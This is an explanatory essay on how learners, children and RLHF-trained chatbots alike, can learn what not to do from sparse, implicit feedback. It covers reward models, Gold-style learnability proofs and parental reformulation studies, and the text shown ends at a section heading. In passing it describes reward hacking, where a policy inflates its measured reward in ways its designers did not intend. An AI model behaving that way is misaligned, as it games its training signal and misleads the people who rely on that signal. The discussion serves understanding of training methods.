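# Learning What Not to Do from Sparse, Implicit Human Feedback

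## What implicit correction is and how a reward model learns from feedback

Implicit correction is a reaction that lets a learner infer, without being told, that something it produced was wrong. Researchers on child language have argued about it for half a century, because parents seldom tell small children outright that their grammar is wrong, yet the children learn the grammar anyway. It has recently become a practical matter for AI developers too, because chatbot users constantly react to answers by complaining, asking again or carrying on, and developers typically discard those reactions.

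People can correct a mistake without grading it or calling it wrong. When a child says "he falled", a parent may answer "he fell?". In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), a user tells a chatbot to answer YES or NO to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies "I said YES or NO only". Whether an AI system can reliably learn from such reactions what it should not do depends on what the reactions contain and how the training works.

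### Kinds of evidence

Positive evidence consists of examples of correct language, such as the word "mice" in a parent's sentence. Negative evidence is information that a particular output is wrong. Indirect negative evidence is an inference that something is wrong because it never occurs where one would expect it. Children who have learned the rule that plurals end in -s often say "mouses". *Of mouses and mans* (Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky, 2022) points out that they rarely hear this word from their caregivers. A child who expects to hear "mouses" when people talk about several mice, but keeps hearing "mice", could conclude that "mouses" is wrong. The inference depends on this expectation, because most of the sentences a child has never heard are correct.

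When a child gets the plural of "mouse" wrong, "No, you say mice" is explicit feedback, and "yes, those are mice!" corrects the error implicitly. In *Feedback to first language learners*, Demetras, Post and Snow (1986) recorded four mothers with their two-year-olds. They counted approval, disapproval and correction as explicit feedback, and repetitions, clarification questions and "move-ons" (replies that carry the conversation forward) as implicit. They reasoned that children talk to get something done. A reply that holds up the conversation is therefore a small failure, which a child can notice before knowing much grammar.

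Other authors divide explicit from implicit feedback differently. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) uses a scale that puts "What did you say?" at the explicit end, next to corrections, and subtler signals, such as whether the reply relates to what the child said, at the implicit end. A broader definition that fits both families and chat logs is that implicit feedback is any reaction that carries information about quality but was not given as a rating. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, give the example of a user who looks at a chart and asks whether the model could label the y-axis.

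A learner who notices such a reaction still has to work out which part of the output caused it, a problem called credit assignment. Demetras and colleagues asked six judges to identify the kind of error behind each implicit reaction. The judges easily recognized mispronunciations such as "evelator" but could not reliably tell the other kinds apart. When a boy said "hat" and his mother asked "She has a hat on?", she might have missed his intention, the meaning of the word or its role in the sentence. Unlike the judges, the boy knew what he meant, but he still had to guess what had puzzled her. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, regard credit assignment as a central challenge because the reaction covers the whole utterance and does not pick out the error. In the chatbot's answer about water, the first word was fine and everything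 after it was the mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues try to locate such mistakes by checking which words in the answer become less probable under the same model when the user's complaint is added to its input.

Feedback can also be sparse in three ways. It may cover few outputs, because users don't comment on most answers. It may carry little information about the output, as when a user replies only "what?" Or there may be only one reaction to a long output, such as a thousand-word answer.

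### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers usually train chatbots on human reactions with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model so that its outputs score higher on a reward learned from people's judgements. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a standard recipe that starts from a language model already able to follow instructions. Developers first collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one.

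From many such choices the developers train a reward model. This is a second model, usually made from the same instruction-following one, that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r, as a prediction of how good people would find the answer. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

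The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

In a made-up example using the water question, answer A is the bare word YES, answer B is "YES, water is wet", and a reward model early in its training scores them 0.2 and 0.8. The formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at σ(−0.6), or about 35%, but the annotator picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which here is −ln 0.354, or about 1.04. To reduce the loss, the training step raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability of A and 1, which is 1 − 0.354, or about 0.65. If the step changed the scores directly, with a step size of 1, A's score would rise to 0.85 and B's would fall to 0.15. The predicted chance of A would then be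 67%, so a second identical choice would move the scores only about half as far.

Training a real reward model cannot change only two scores, because it changes internal weights that all the scores share. A judgement about water therefore also affects the scores of answers that no annotator saw. This is also how the method deals with the first kind of sparseness, because people judge a small number of outputs and the reward model scores all the others. Those other scores are guesses, and they get worse as the outputs become less like the ones people judged.

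The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. The reward model therefore has no zero point below which an answer counts as wrong. This matters for learning what not to do, because the losing answer in a comparison may be acceptable, or both answers may be terrible. RLHF does show a model which types of response it should avoid, as Lambert writes, but a comparison on its own shows only that one answer was worse than another.

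### From the reward model to the policy

In the last step the developers train the policy, meaning the chatbot itself, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. They look for the policy that maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a request, y is the policy's answer, π is the policy and π_ref is the model that training started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

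Suppose the starting model answers with the bare YES 20% of the time and with the full sentence 80% of the time, and ignore all other answers. The scores are now 0.85 and 0.15. With β = 1, the gap of 0.7 doubles the odds of YES, raising its share to 33%. With β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by about 1,000, raising the share to more than 99%. A low β therefore strengthens the effect of the correction, but it also strengthens the effect of the reward model's mistakes. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward in ways that the people who set up the reward did not want. Lambert presents the penalty as a guard against this, since the reward is at best a stand-in for what people want.

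Two algorithms come up repeatedly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) has the policy generate answers, scores them with a reward model, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely in small, limited steps. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, as *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) summarises it.

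The standard RLHF recipe gives one reward to a whole response, however long, so the third kind of sparseness is part of its design. RLHF is now only one part of a chatbot's later training. Lambert places it beside instruction tuning, which teaches the model to imitate good answers, and a newer form of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Reward models matter most for tasks where a program can't do this.

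A parent's "he fell?" does not fit this recipe because nobody compared two sentences. A reward model can instead be trained to predict the reaction. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi labelled caregivers' responses in recorded conversations and trained reward models to predict, from the child's utterance, how favourable the response would be. Such a model learns what tends to please or puzzle a caregiver, so it learns grammar only to the extent that the caregiver's reactions depend on it.

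### Which reactions correspond

Caregivers' and users' reactions can be compared by what the learner gets from them. The usual categories for users' reactions come from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya et al., 2024), which sorts replies in chat logs into praise, rephrasing, requests for clarification, and complaints with or without a correction.

| What the learner gets | From a caregiver | From a chatbot user |
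|---|---|---|
| A sign of success | "okay", "yeah" | "Great job!" |
| No objection | Carries on the conversation | Moves to the next request |
| A sign of failure, but not its place | "huh?", "what?" | "That's wrong" |
| An open correction | "No, you say mice" | "I said YES or NO only" |
| The corrected output itself | "He fell?" | An edit of the model's text |
| Another try at the other person's own message | Asks the same question in new words | Rephrases the request |

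Parents' feedback and users' feedback match only loosely in places. Demetras and colleagues treated a move-on as implicit approval, whereas Liu, Zhang and Choi do not count a user's next request as feedback. "Clarification" also means different things in the two settings. A mother who says "what?" has not understood the child, and Nikolaus and colleagues, in *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*, found that caregivers ask for clarification more often after ungrammatical utterances. A user who asks for clarification has usually understood the answer and wants something it left out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues place such requests between praise and complaint.

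The easiest mistake is to treat a parent's reformulation as equivalent to a user's rephrasing. A reformulation is a teacher's corrected version of what the learner has just said, called a recast in research on language teaching. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, explain why it can be informative. The parent keeps the child's meaning but changes the form, so the child can infer that it is a correction and locate the error by comparing the two versions, as when "he falled" becomes "he fell?"

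A rephrasing is a user's second attempt at their own request. For example, a user asks for "something about the picnic", gets a poem, and then asks for "a short invitation to the picnic". Comparing the two requests shows how the user might have worded the first one. It does not show what the invitation should say, or whether the poem was a bad answer or the first request was vague. The terminology can also be confusing, because Liu, Zhang and Choi mention another classification of user replies that uses "reformulations" for what they call rephrasing.

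An edit is much closer to what the parent does. When a user corrects an email that the model drafted, there are two versions to compare, as there are with the child's sentence. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that one edit yields three kinds of training data. The edited text is an example to imitate. The two texts together form a comparison in which the edited one is preferred. The number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other is a quantity that training can try to reduce. When the user has fixed only the worst parts of a poor draft, it is safer to treat the edit as a comparison than as an example to imitate, because the edited text is better than the original but still not good.

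Edits still need to be interpreted with care. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) describes an earlier project on clinical notes that treated every change by a clinician as the right answer, and warns against this assumption based on its own findings. The assumption might fail because an edit may reflect one person's taste or add a fact that the model could not have known.

### Information and uptake

Two things have to hold before implicit correction can teach anybody anything. The signal must contain the information, and the learner must extract it.

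Even a clear reaction can be a poor training signal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The recipe contained no error, even though the reply reads like a complaint with a correction. A model that took the reply as a general lesson would start giving vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

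The learner can fall short too. In the recordings that Waller and colleagues examined, parents reformulated children's plurals only when the plural was wrong, which makes a reformulation about as clear a sign of error as one could ask for. In their very next reply, the children were nevertheless about twice as likely to repeat the error as to take up the correct form. (They may have learned something without showing it at once, so this is weak evidence that the correction was wasted.)

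Experiments on machines can separate the two possibilities more cleanly. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi included an idealised reward that targets grammatical errors directly. If a model improves under that reward but not under one based on caregivers' reactions, the model was able to improve and the problem lies somewhere in the caregiver-based reward. The problem could still arise in either of two places, because RLHF trains both a reward model and a policy. Caregivers may say "what?" more often after bad grammar, but the reward model may still learn to predict "what?" from the length of the sentence. Or the reward model may get the grammar right, but the policy may never produce the faulty sentence during training, so that sentence never receives a low score.

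## What can be proved about learners who are never told they are wrong

A learner whose mistakes get no reaction has only correct examples to learn from. In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model of this situation, and theorists still build on it. They can use it to prove that a learner often cannot work out what is wrong from correct examples alone, but always can from complete and reliable labels. Implicit feedback falls between these two, and theorists have recently begun to study some of the cases in between.

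### Gold's model

In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings, and every string outside the set is wrong. The learner knows a collection of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives an endless stream of examples and guesses a language after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, even if it never knows it has reached that point. Gold called this identification in the limit.

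Gold compared two kinds of stream, texts and informants. A text contains only correct strings, in any order, and every correct string eventually appears in it. An informant contains every string, each labeled correct or incorrect. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) restate in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, a learner given an informant can identify the target language in any countable collection (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), but a learner given a text fails on some very simple collections.

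One of these consists of the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers. Suppose a learner could identify each of these sets from a text. A teacher shows it the number 1 repeatedly. This is a valid text for {1}, so the learner must eventually guess {1}. The teacher then repeats 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, which it must eventually do because the stream is now a valid text for that set. The teacher does the same with 3, 4 and so on for ever. The whole stream contains every whole number, so it is a valid text for the set of all whole numbers. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on that set. Therefore no learner can identify every set in the collection.

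The learner could escape this trap by guessing "all whole numbers" early and keeping that guess. But if the target is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, the learner has overgeneralised, and no example will ever contradict the guess, because every example is a whole number. Similarly, a child who believes that "mice" and "mouses" are both correct will never be contradicted by hearing "mice". A single label, such as "6 is wrong", would refute the number learner's guess at once.

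When every string comes with a label, a learner can identify any language in a countable collection by always guessing the first language on its list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language listed before the target differs from it on some string, and the label for that string rules the wrong language out. Only finitely many languages come before the target, so the learner eventually reaches it and never changes its guess again.

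In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify from correct examples alone. Every language in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its own strings that no smaller language in the collection and inside it also contains in full. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess that language without the risk that the target is a smaller one inside it. For example, a collection might contain the set {1, …, m} for every m, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. The number 5 alone is a tell-tale for {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, but the infinite set has no tell-tale, because any finite selection from it also fits inside {1, …, m}, where m is the largest number selected. If the infinite set were removed, the learner could identify any of the remaining sets by guessing all numbers up to the largest one it had seen.

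Gold's result has been used to argue that some knowledge of language is innate. As Johnson (2004) sets out the argument, if children receive no negative information, something else must stop them from settling on too large a language, and the most plausible candidate is an inborn ability specific to language. *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* recounts that Gold himself noted the tension between his result and studies of children, who seemed to learn mostly from correct examples and to ignore corrections. Researchers still dispute whether parents really supply no negative evidence. Even if they supply none, the theorem shows only that something, not necessarily inborn, must narrow the candidate languages or make the examples more informative than an arbitrary text.

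### Producing correct strings is easier

A speaker can say something correct in a language without knowing the language's exact limits. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan built on this fact in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). Their learner outputs a string at each step, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every output is a correct string that it has not yet seen. They proved that a learner can succeed from correct examples alone for every countable collection of infinite languages.

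A variation on the number example shows why. Suppose the target contains all even numbers, plus either the odd numbers up to some limit or all odd numbers. A learner can never be sure from examples whether there is a limit, so identification fails for the same reason as before. But the learner can keep producing unseen even numbers without ever making a mistake.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method finds safe ground of this kind automatically. At each step the learner looks at a longer stretch of its numbered list and keeps the languages that fit all the examples so far. A fitting language is critical if it lies inside every fitting language earlier in the list, and the learner outputs a new string from the last critical language it has found. Languages ahead of the target that lack one of its strings drop out when that string appears. Once they have all dropped out, every earlier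 language left contains the whole target, so the target is critical and any critical language further down the list must lie inside it. From then on the outputs are correct, although the learner may never find out which language the target is.

The cautious learner avoids errors by giving up breadth. In the example, it never produces an odd number, even if all odd numbers are correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed the same tendency in their algorithm, which at first covers much of the language but makes mistakes, and later avoids mistakes by covering less. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most collections this trade-off is unavoidable for a large class of generators, including ones that predict text one token at a time. They assumed random examples from the target, and said a generator has breadth if, with probability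 approaching 1 as examples accumulate, it can produce every correct string not yet seen. They point out that avoiding errors without breadth is trivial, because a model that outputs only "I am a language model" never outputs anything false. When the learner also gets negative examples, it can have both breadth and correctness for every countable collection.

A model without negative evidence can learn to give only good answers, but in general it cannot learn the exact boundary between good answers and errors. Correct examples may therefore be enough if "learning what not to do" means only avoiding errors, but the model needs more than that if it must also be able to give every kind of good answer.

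### Judging outputs is as hard as identification

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple version of a reward model's job, which is to judge answers rather than produce them. In this setup, the target language contains all true statements, and a set G contains everything that a particular language model can output. A detector receives true statements one by one and can check whether any given statement belongs to G. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether G contains anything false.

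They proved that a detector can do this from true statements alone for exactly those collections in which a learner can identify the target. One direction is straightforward, because a learner that has identified the target can go through all possible statements in order and look for one that is in G but not in the target.

For the other direction, suppose that a working detector exists. The learner pretends that each candidate language is the output of a language model and runs the detector on it. The detector eventually flags every candidate that is too large, since it contains false statements. A candidate that lacks some true statement drops out when that statement turns up among the examples. The learner guesses the first candidate that passes both tests, and in the end this is the target. Judging is therefore harder than speaking in this model, since generation is possible for many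 collections in which detection is not. (The sets of multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on, which Karbasi and colleagues offer as an impossible case, are actually an easy one. The smallest number in each set identifies it.)

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection when the stream also contains labelled false statements. The detector reports no problem until the stream presents a statement that is labelled "false" and belongs to G. If G contains a false statement, that statement will eventually appear with its label.

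Karbasi and colleagues present this as theoretical support for RLHF, but it is fairly weak support. In the proof, the labels are always right and eventually cover every possible statement, whereas annotators see a tiny share of a chatbot's possible outputs and only compare them with each other. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible when some labels are wrong, as is normal in implicit feedback. However, their standard is strict. A detector fails if it misses one false statement among infinitely many, and a reward model could perform much worse than that and still be useful.

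### What a few answers can add

Theorists have also studied learners that can make membership queries, which means asking whether a given string belongs to the target and getting a truthful yes or no. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) compared learners with limited and unlimited queries in *Language Generation in the Limit*, which shares its main title with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's earlier paper. A learner with unlimited queries can ask about every string in turn, which gives it the same information as Gold's informant, so it can identify the target in any countable collection.

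A finite number of queries, however, adds nothing to what a learner can generate in the limit. To prove this, Bai and colleagues start with a learner that uses a fixed number of queries and build one that uses none. Whenever the original learner would ask about a string, the new one answers yes if the string has already appeared among the examples and no if it has not. With each new example, it starts again from the beginning and revises its answers. Some of its early noes will be wrong, but every correct string eventually appears in the stream, so each wrong no becomes a yes. Since there are only finitely many questions, the answers are all correct and stop changing after some finite time, and after that the new learner behaves like the original.

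This result concerns only what is possible eventually, which can take a very long time. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, asked how many different examples a learner needs before it is guaranteed never to make another mistake, whichever candidate is the target and whatever order the examples arrive in. For finite collections, they proved that truthful answers can greatly lower the upper bound on this number.

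One family they studied is the partially ordered languages. A simple machine can recognise such a language by reading a string symbol by symbol and moving between internal states, without ever returning to a state it has left. The size of the language is the number of states. For example, a learner might have ten candidate languages of size 3 over an alphabet of two symbols. If the candidates that still fit the examples have only finitely many strings in common, and the examples have used them all up, any new string the learner outputs could be wrong.

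The upper bound comes from counting how many strings the candidates could share in that case. When all ten machines read a shared string side by side, each symbol must move at least one of them into a new state. If a symbol left them all where they were, repeating it would produce infinitely many shared strings. A machine with three states can move at most twice, so a shared string has at most 10 × 2 = 20 symbols. There are fewer than 2²¹ strings of that length or shorter, so about 2.1 million examples are always enough.

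Now the learner can ask four questions. For each one, it picks two remaining candidates and asks about a string that belongs to only one of them. Either answer rules out at least one candidate, so at most six are left after four questions. The longest shared string now has 6 × 2 = 12 symbols, and the bound falls to 2¹³, or 8,192 examples.

The two results are compatible. Bai and colleagues show that a learner can replace a few answers by waiting, and Butoi and Cotterell show that the answers can shorten the guaranteed wait. However, this saving applies to an upper bound and does not always occur. Butoi and Cotterell also constructed collections in which questions may be useless until only one candidate is left. In one collection of ten languages, any two or more share exactly the same 3,628,800 strings. In the worst case each question removes only one language, so after eight questions two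 languages remain, and they still share all of those strings. A long wait need not mean many mistakes, though. Butoi and Cotterell cite a result by Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold that, with ten candidates, some learner makes at most three mistakes in total, even if a very long time may pass before the last one.

### When silence is evidence

In Gold's model, the teacher may present examples in any order and as often as she likes, so the learner can conclude nothing from what is missing. If the learner can assume that the examples are a random sample of the language, missing examples become evidence of what the language excludes. The size principle quantifies this indirect negative evidence.

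Suppose a broad rule allows 2,000 sentences and a narrow rule allows 1,000 of the same ones. If a speaker picks sentences at random from those the rule allows, any particular sentence has a chance of 1 in 1,000 under the narrow rule and 1 in 2,000 under the broad one. Each example that fits both rules therefore favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1. Ten independent examples that all fit the narrow rule favour it by

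(2,000 / 1,000)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

A learner who initially thought the broad rule 100 times more likely should now think the narrow one about ten times more likely. A single example outside the narrow rule would disprove it. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* illustrates the shift toward the narrow rule with an invented word, "fep". If someone gives three Dalmatians as examples of a "fep", the word probably means Dalmatian, because choosing only Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if it meant any dog.

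The strength of the evidence depends on how much narrower the rule is. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* describes a model of how infants learn patterns in three-syllable nonsense words. With ten possible syllables, 100 words end in "di", 100 begin with the same syllable twice, and only ten do both. If the infant keeps hearing words that do both, each one favours the combined pattern over either single pattern by 10 to 1.

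The calculation fails when the sampling assumption is false. If the first chapter of a textbook uses only the present tense, a student would be wrong to conclude that the language has no past tense, because the textbook's author chose which tense to teach first. The calculation also fails when the examples are not independent, because ten repetitions of one nursery rhyme are not ten pieces of evidence. Sentences that only the broad rule allows may also be rare. If the broad rule is correct and these sentences make up 5% of what people say, the probability that ten examples include none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The odds in favour of the narrow rule are then about 1.7 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1.

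A learner can also settle on a rule that is too narrow. The size principle favors the narrowest rule that fits the examples, which is always "only these sentences are correct", so it must be balanced, usually by a prior preference for simple rules. With a suitable prior, such learners can do well. *One model for the learning of language* presents a program that learns grammars from fairly few correct examples, even though it starts with a very wide range of possible rules.

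People seem to consider how examples were produced when they learn from them. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught adults a small artificial language in which one verb appeared 18 times in one word order and never in another. Two groups saw the same sentences with the same information about which were grammatical. One group learned that an adult speaker had produced the grammatical sentences. The other guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then saw the answer. Participants who thought they were hearing a speaker overwhelmingly rejected the verb in the word order they had never seen it in, while most of those who had classified sentences accepted it.

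The same distinction applies to the two kinds of model in RLHF. A language model learns in its initial training to match the distribution of its text, so it gives a low probability to expressions that never appear where others regularly do. A reward model is closer to the learner who classifies sentences. Hsu and Griffiths modeled that learner with logistic regression, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies the same logistic function to differences in score. The formula has no term for how often a kind of answer occurs, so a bad answer's absence from the comparisons does not lower its score.

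### From the proofs to people's reactions

The positive results about queries require that the answers are truthful and that the learner chooses the questions, and implicit feedback meets neither condition. Butoi and Cotterell say that their assumptions suit tasks such as producing output in a fixed format, where "the oracle is a validator rather than a human".

Truthful answers matter because the learner in their proof eliminates candidates permanently. If it asks about a correct string and receives a false no, it eliminates the target. False examples can also do harm. Bai and colleagues constructed a collection in which the learner uses the number 0 to tell which of two types of language it faces. In one type it can safely count upwards forever once it has gone far enough, and in the other it can safely count downwards. With a single false 0 among the examples, the learner can no longer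 be guaranteed to succeed. That collection is artificial and uncountable, and the harm is much smaller for finite collections. Butoi and Cotterell show that if at most k examples are false and the learner knows k, it needs at most k more examples per candidate. With three false examples and ten candidates, that is at most 30 more.

Users, however, keep making mistakes. Li and colleagues studied a learner that sees pairs of strings and is told only that one string in each pair is right and the other wrong, which is not true of the false pairs. They proved that if the number of false pairs grows without limit, however slowly, no learner can reliably tell any two languages apart. This holds even for a growth rate of log log n, or about three false pairs in the first billion. The proof assumes an adversarial teacher, who can fill the time between false pairs with true ones that fit both languages.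 Users rarely try to deceive a chatbot like this, and their random errors tend to average out over many reactions. The psychologist Gary Marcus calculated how many repetitions a child would need to average out such errors. Systematic errors don't average out, so if users regularly complain about correct answers they dislike, more complaints make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The choice of questions is just as important. In the proofs, the learner asks about the string that separates two candidates. A chatbot gets reactions only to what it has already said, in conversations whose subjects the users choose. To ask about an answer that might be wrong, it would have to give that answer to somebody, which would sometimes mean making mistakes on purpose. Developers regain some control when they select outputs and pay annotators to compare them, but nobody selects the outputs that ordinary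 users object to.

Even perfectly honest users would not fit the model completely, because it assumes there is one correct language to find. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) notes that earlier work on noise and feedback keeps a single target and only limits how far the data may depart from it. The user in the previous section wanted a vegan pasta recipe, and the next user wants bacon in it. Both are telling the truth, but a learner that treats their reactions as answers about the same target will find no candidate that fits both, unless it also learns whose request it is answering.

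## What recordings of parents and children show

The proofs about learners who see only correct examples apply to children only if children get no information about their errors. For years most researchers thought they got none, largely because of one 1970 study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon.

### Brown and Hanlon's count

Brown and Hanlon studied transcripts of three children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking at home. They sorted the children's utterances into well-formed and "primitive" ones and then, as Demetras and colleagues describe it, made two comparisons. In the first, they counted replies that openly approved or disapproved. In the second, which covered only the children's questions and negative sentences, they counted replies showing that the mother had misunderstood or not understood. They reasoned that badly formed sentences should fail to communicate more often. They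 found no difference between well-formed and primitive utterances in either comparison.

The mothers approved or disapproved of a child's statement based on whether it was true. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) quotes an exchange from the same children's transcripts in which a child says "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" and an adult answers "That's right." The child's sentence contains three grammatical mistakes, and a learner who took approval to mean that the grammar was correct would keep all of them.

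B. F. Skinner proposed in 1957 that adults shape a child's speech by rewarding rough attempts at first and insisting on closer ones later. Noam Chomsky replied in 1959 that he could find no support for this, and Brown and Hanlon's result seemed to confirm his suspicion. From the late 1970s, theorists such as Steven Pinker took it as a premise that children get no negative evidence, and argued that inborn knowledge must therefore keep them from overgeneralising. Morgan and colleagues, who also think inborn constraints are necessary, call the factual support for the premise "rather slim". That support consisted of Brown and Hanlon's study, some anecdotes and the fact that nobody had clearly shown how negative evidence might reach a child. Brown and Hanlon had found that adults' use of "yes" and "no" doesn't depend on whether the child's sentence is grammatical, which leaves open whether other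 replies do.

In 2023, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* still stated that children "do not have access to negative evidence", and treated this as an important difference between children and language models trained on human feedback. It acknowledged that caregivers sometimes reformulate what children say, but said that their corrections often concern pronunciation and meaning.

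Brown and Hanlon were right about explicit feedback. *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman, 1984) reports the same result for 40 mothers and their children. In the four homes that Demetras and colleagues recorded, an average of 15% of the mothers' immediate replies openly approved of what the child had said and 3% corrected it. Corrections were at least as likely to follow a good sentence as a bad one, and all the explicit feedback was about meaning, except that one mother approved of "please". *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* reports that "right", "correct" and "yes" outnumber their opposites by about 20 to 1 in CHILDES, a large public archive of conversations with children.

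### Repetitions, questions and moving on

Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues also counted how often mothers repeated what their child had said, using ten mother-child pairs in each of four age groups. Mothers of two-year-olds repeated ill-formed sentences more often than well-formed ones, but mothers of three- and four-year-olds did not. This was the first sign that parents do react to grammar, but it was hard to interpret. The count combined corrected versions with exact echoes, and a child would more naturally take an exact echo to mean that the sentence was fine.

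Demetras and colleagues distinguished between kinds of repetition. Their samples were small, 30 to 45 minutes of play or eating for most of the children, but they coded every utterance, including single words. After well-formed utterances, all four mothers most often carried on with the conversation. After ill-formed ones, three of the four most often asked a clarification question, while the fourth still tended to carry on. Exact repetitions mainly followed well-formed utterances, as one would expect if repeating an utterance confirms it.

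These were tendencies, and the exceptions could mislead a child. Demetras and colleagues worried more about negative reactions to correct speech than about errors that drew no reaction, since a child who revised a good rule after each puzzled question would never finish learning. They suggest that children may wait for several reactions before changing a rule. One mother questioned 28% of her daughter's well-formed utterances. Across the four pairs, the less often a mother questioned correct speech, the more advanced her child was. Children who speak clearly give their mothers less reason to ask, so this pattern does not show that fewer misleading questions speed up learning.

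In 1988 John Neil Bohannon and Laura Stanowicz reported that adults reformulated a modest share of children's ill-formed utterances, and drew a large conclusion. If the people children talk to provide corrective feedback, they argued, many of the inborn constraints that linguists had proposed would become unnecessary. How often adults reformulate depends a great deal on the error, as later counts from Adam, Eve and Sarah show:

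| Error | Whose speech | Share that adults reformulated |
|---|---|---|
| Any ill-formed utterance | Youngest group in Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues | 21%, including exact repetitions |
| Any ill-formed utterance | Children in Bohannon and Stanowicz's study | 15% |
| Missing article ("I want piece of it") | Adam, Eve, Sarah | 35%, 41%, 35% of adult replies |
| Malformed question ("What dat come from?") | Adam, Eve, Sarah | 8%, 26%, 6% of adult replies |

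The last two rows come from Morgan and colleagues, who point out that missing articles make up a substantial part of children's errors, so if adults reformulate these so often, they must reformulate some other errors quite rarely. A child could therefore get plenty of help with "a" and "the" but very little with some other kinds of error.

### Same meaning, different form

The fullest case that reformulations work as corrections comes from Chouinard and Clark's *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*. They analysed recordings of five children between the ages of two and four, three of them learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated erroneous utterances significantly more often than they repeated error-free ones. In both languages they did so at similar rates for errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and syntax. Grammar therefore gets its share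 of this kind of feedback, whereas explicit feedback largely ignores it. (The uneven rates in the table don't contradict this, since two errors within one broad category can get very different treatment.)

According to Chouinard and Clark, the habit arises because small children are hard to understand, so parents keep having to check what they mean. Sometimes a parent interrupts the conversation to ask "he fell?" and waits for an answer. Sometimes she uses the correct form in a reply that continues the conversation, such as "yes, he fell off the swing". In both cases she keeps the child's meaning but changes the form, which lets the child find the error.

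To find out whether children notice the corrections, Chouinard and Clark looked at how they replied. In the made-up example, a child who hears "yes, he fell off the swing" might repeat the corrected word, begin his next turn with "yeah", pick up the new information about the swing, or object that nobody fell. Chouinard and Clark found all four kinds of response. The objections are the strongest evidence, because a child can reject a parent's version only by comparing it with what he had in mind, and the argument depends on that comparison. But "yeah" may mean only that the parent has understood, and a child who responds in all four ways can still say "falled" the next morning.

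Morgan and colleagues had already raised a harder problem, which is that parents also reword correct sentences. In their hypothetical example, one child asks "What that can do?" and hears "What can that do?", while another says "He turned the light on" and hears "Yes, he turned on the light." Both replies keep the meaning and move a word. Only the first child made a mistake, but a learner would have to know English already to tell the two cases apart. If the second child takes the reply as a correction, he rejects a correct sentence.

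He may get the form back later, when he hears an adult say "turned the light on". But then, Morgan and colleagues argue, he also has evidence that rewording isn't correction. A real reformulation can also be incomplete. When one of the three children said "Sun fall down", the adult replied "The sun fall down?", which added the article but left the verb as it was. So when an adult expresses a child's meaning in a different form, the child can infer only that he probably made an error. Chouinard and Clark's comparison suggests that this inference is right more often than chance, and a learner who tracks frequencies could use it.

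In Chouinard and Clark's recordings, adults reformulated more for the younger children, who made more errors. *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning*, a 2026 study of how children learn to handle questions and answers, likewise found that caregivers' feedback, including reformulation, changes as children develop. Morgan and colleagues instead suggest that reformulation declines because the parents sense that it isn't getting rid of the errors.

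### Clarification requests

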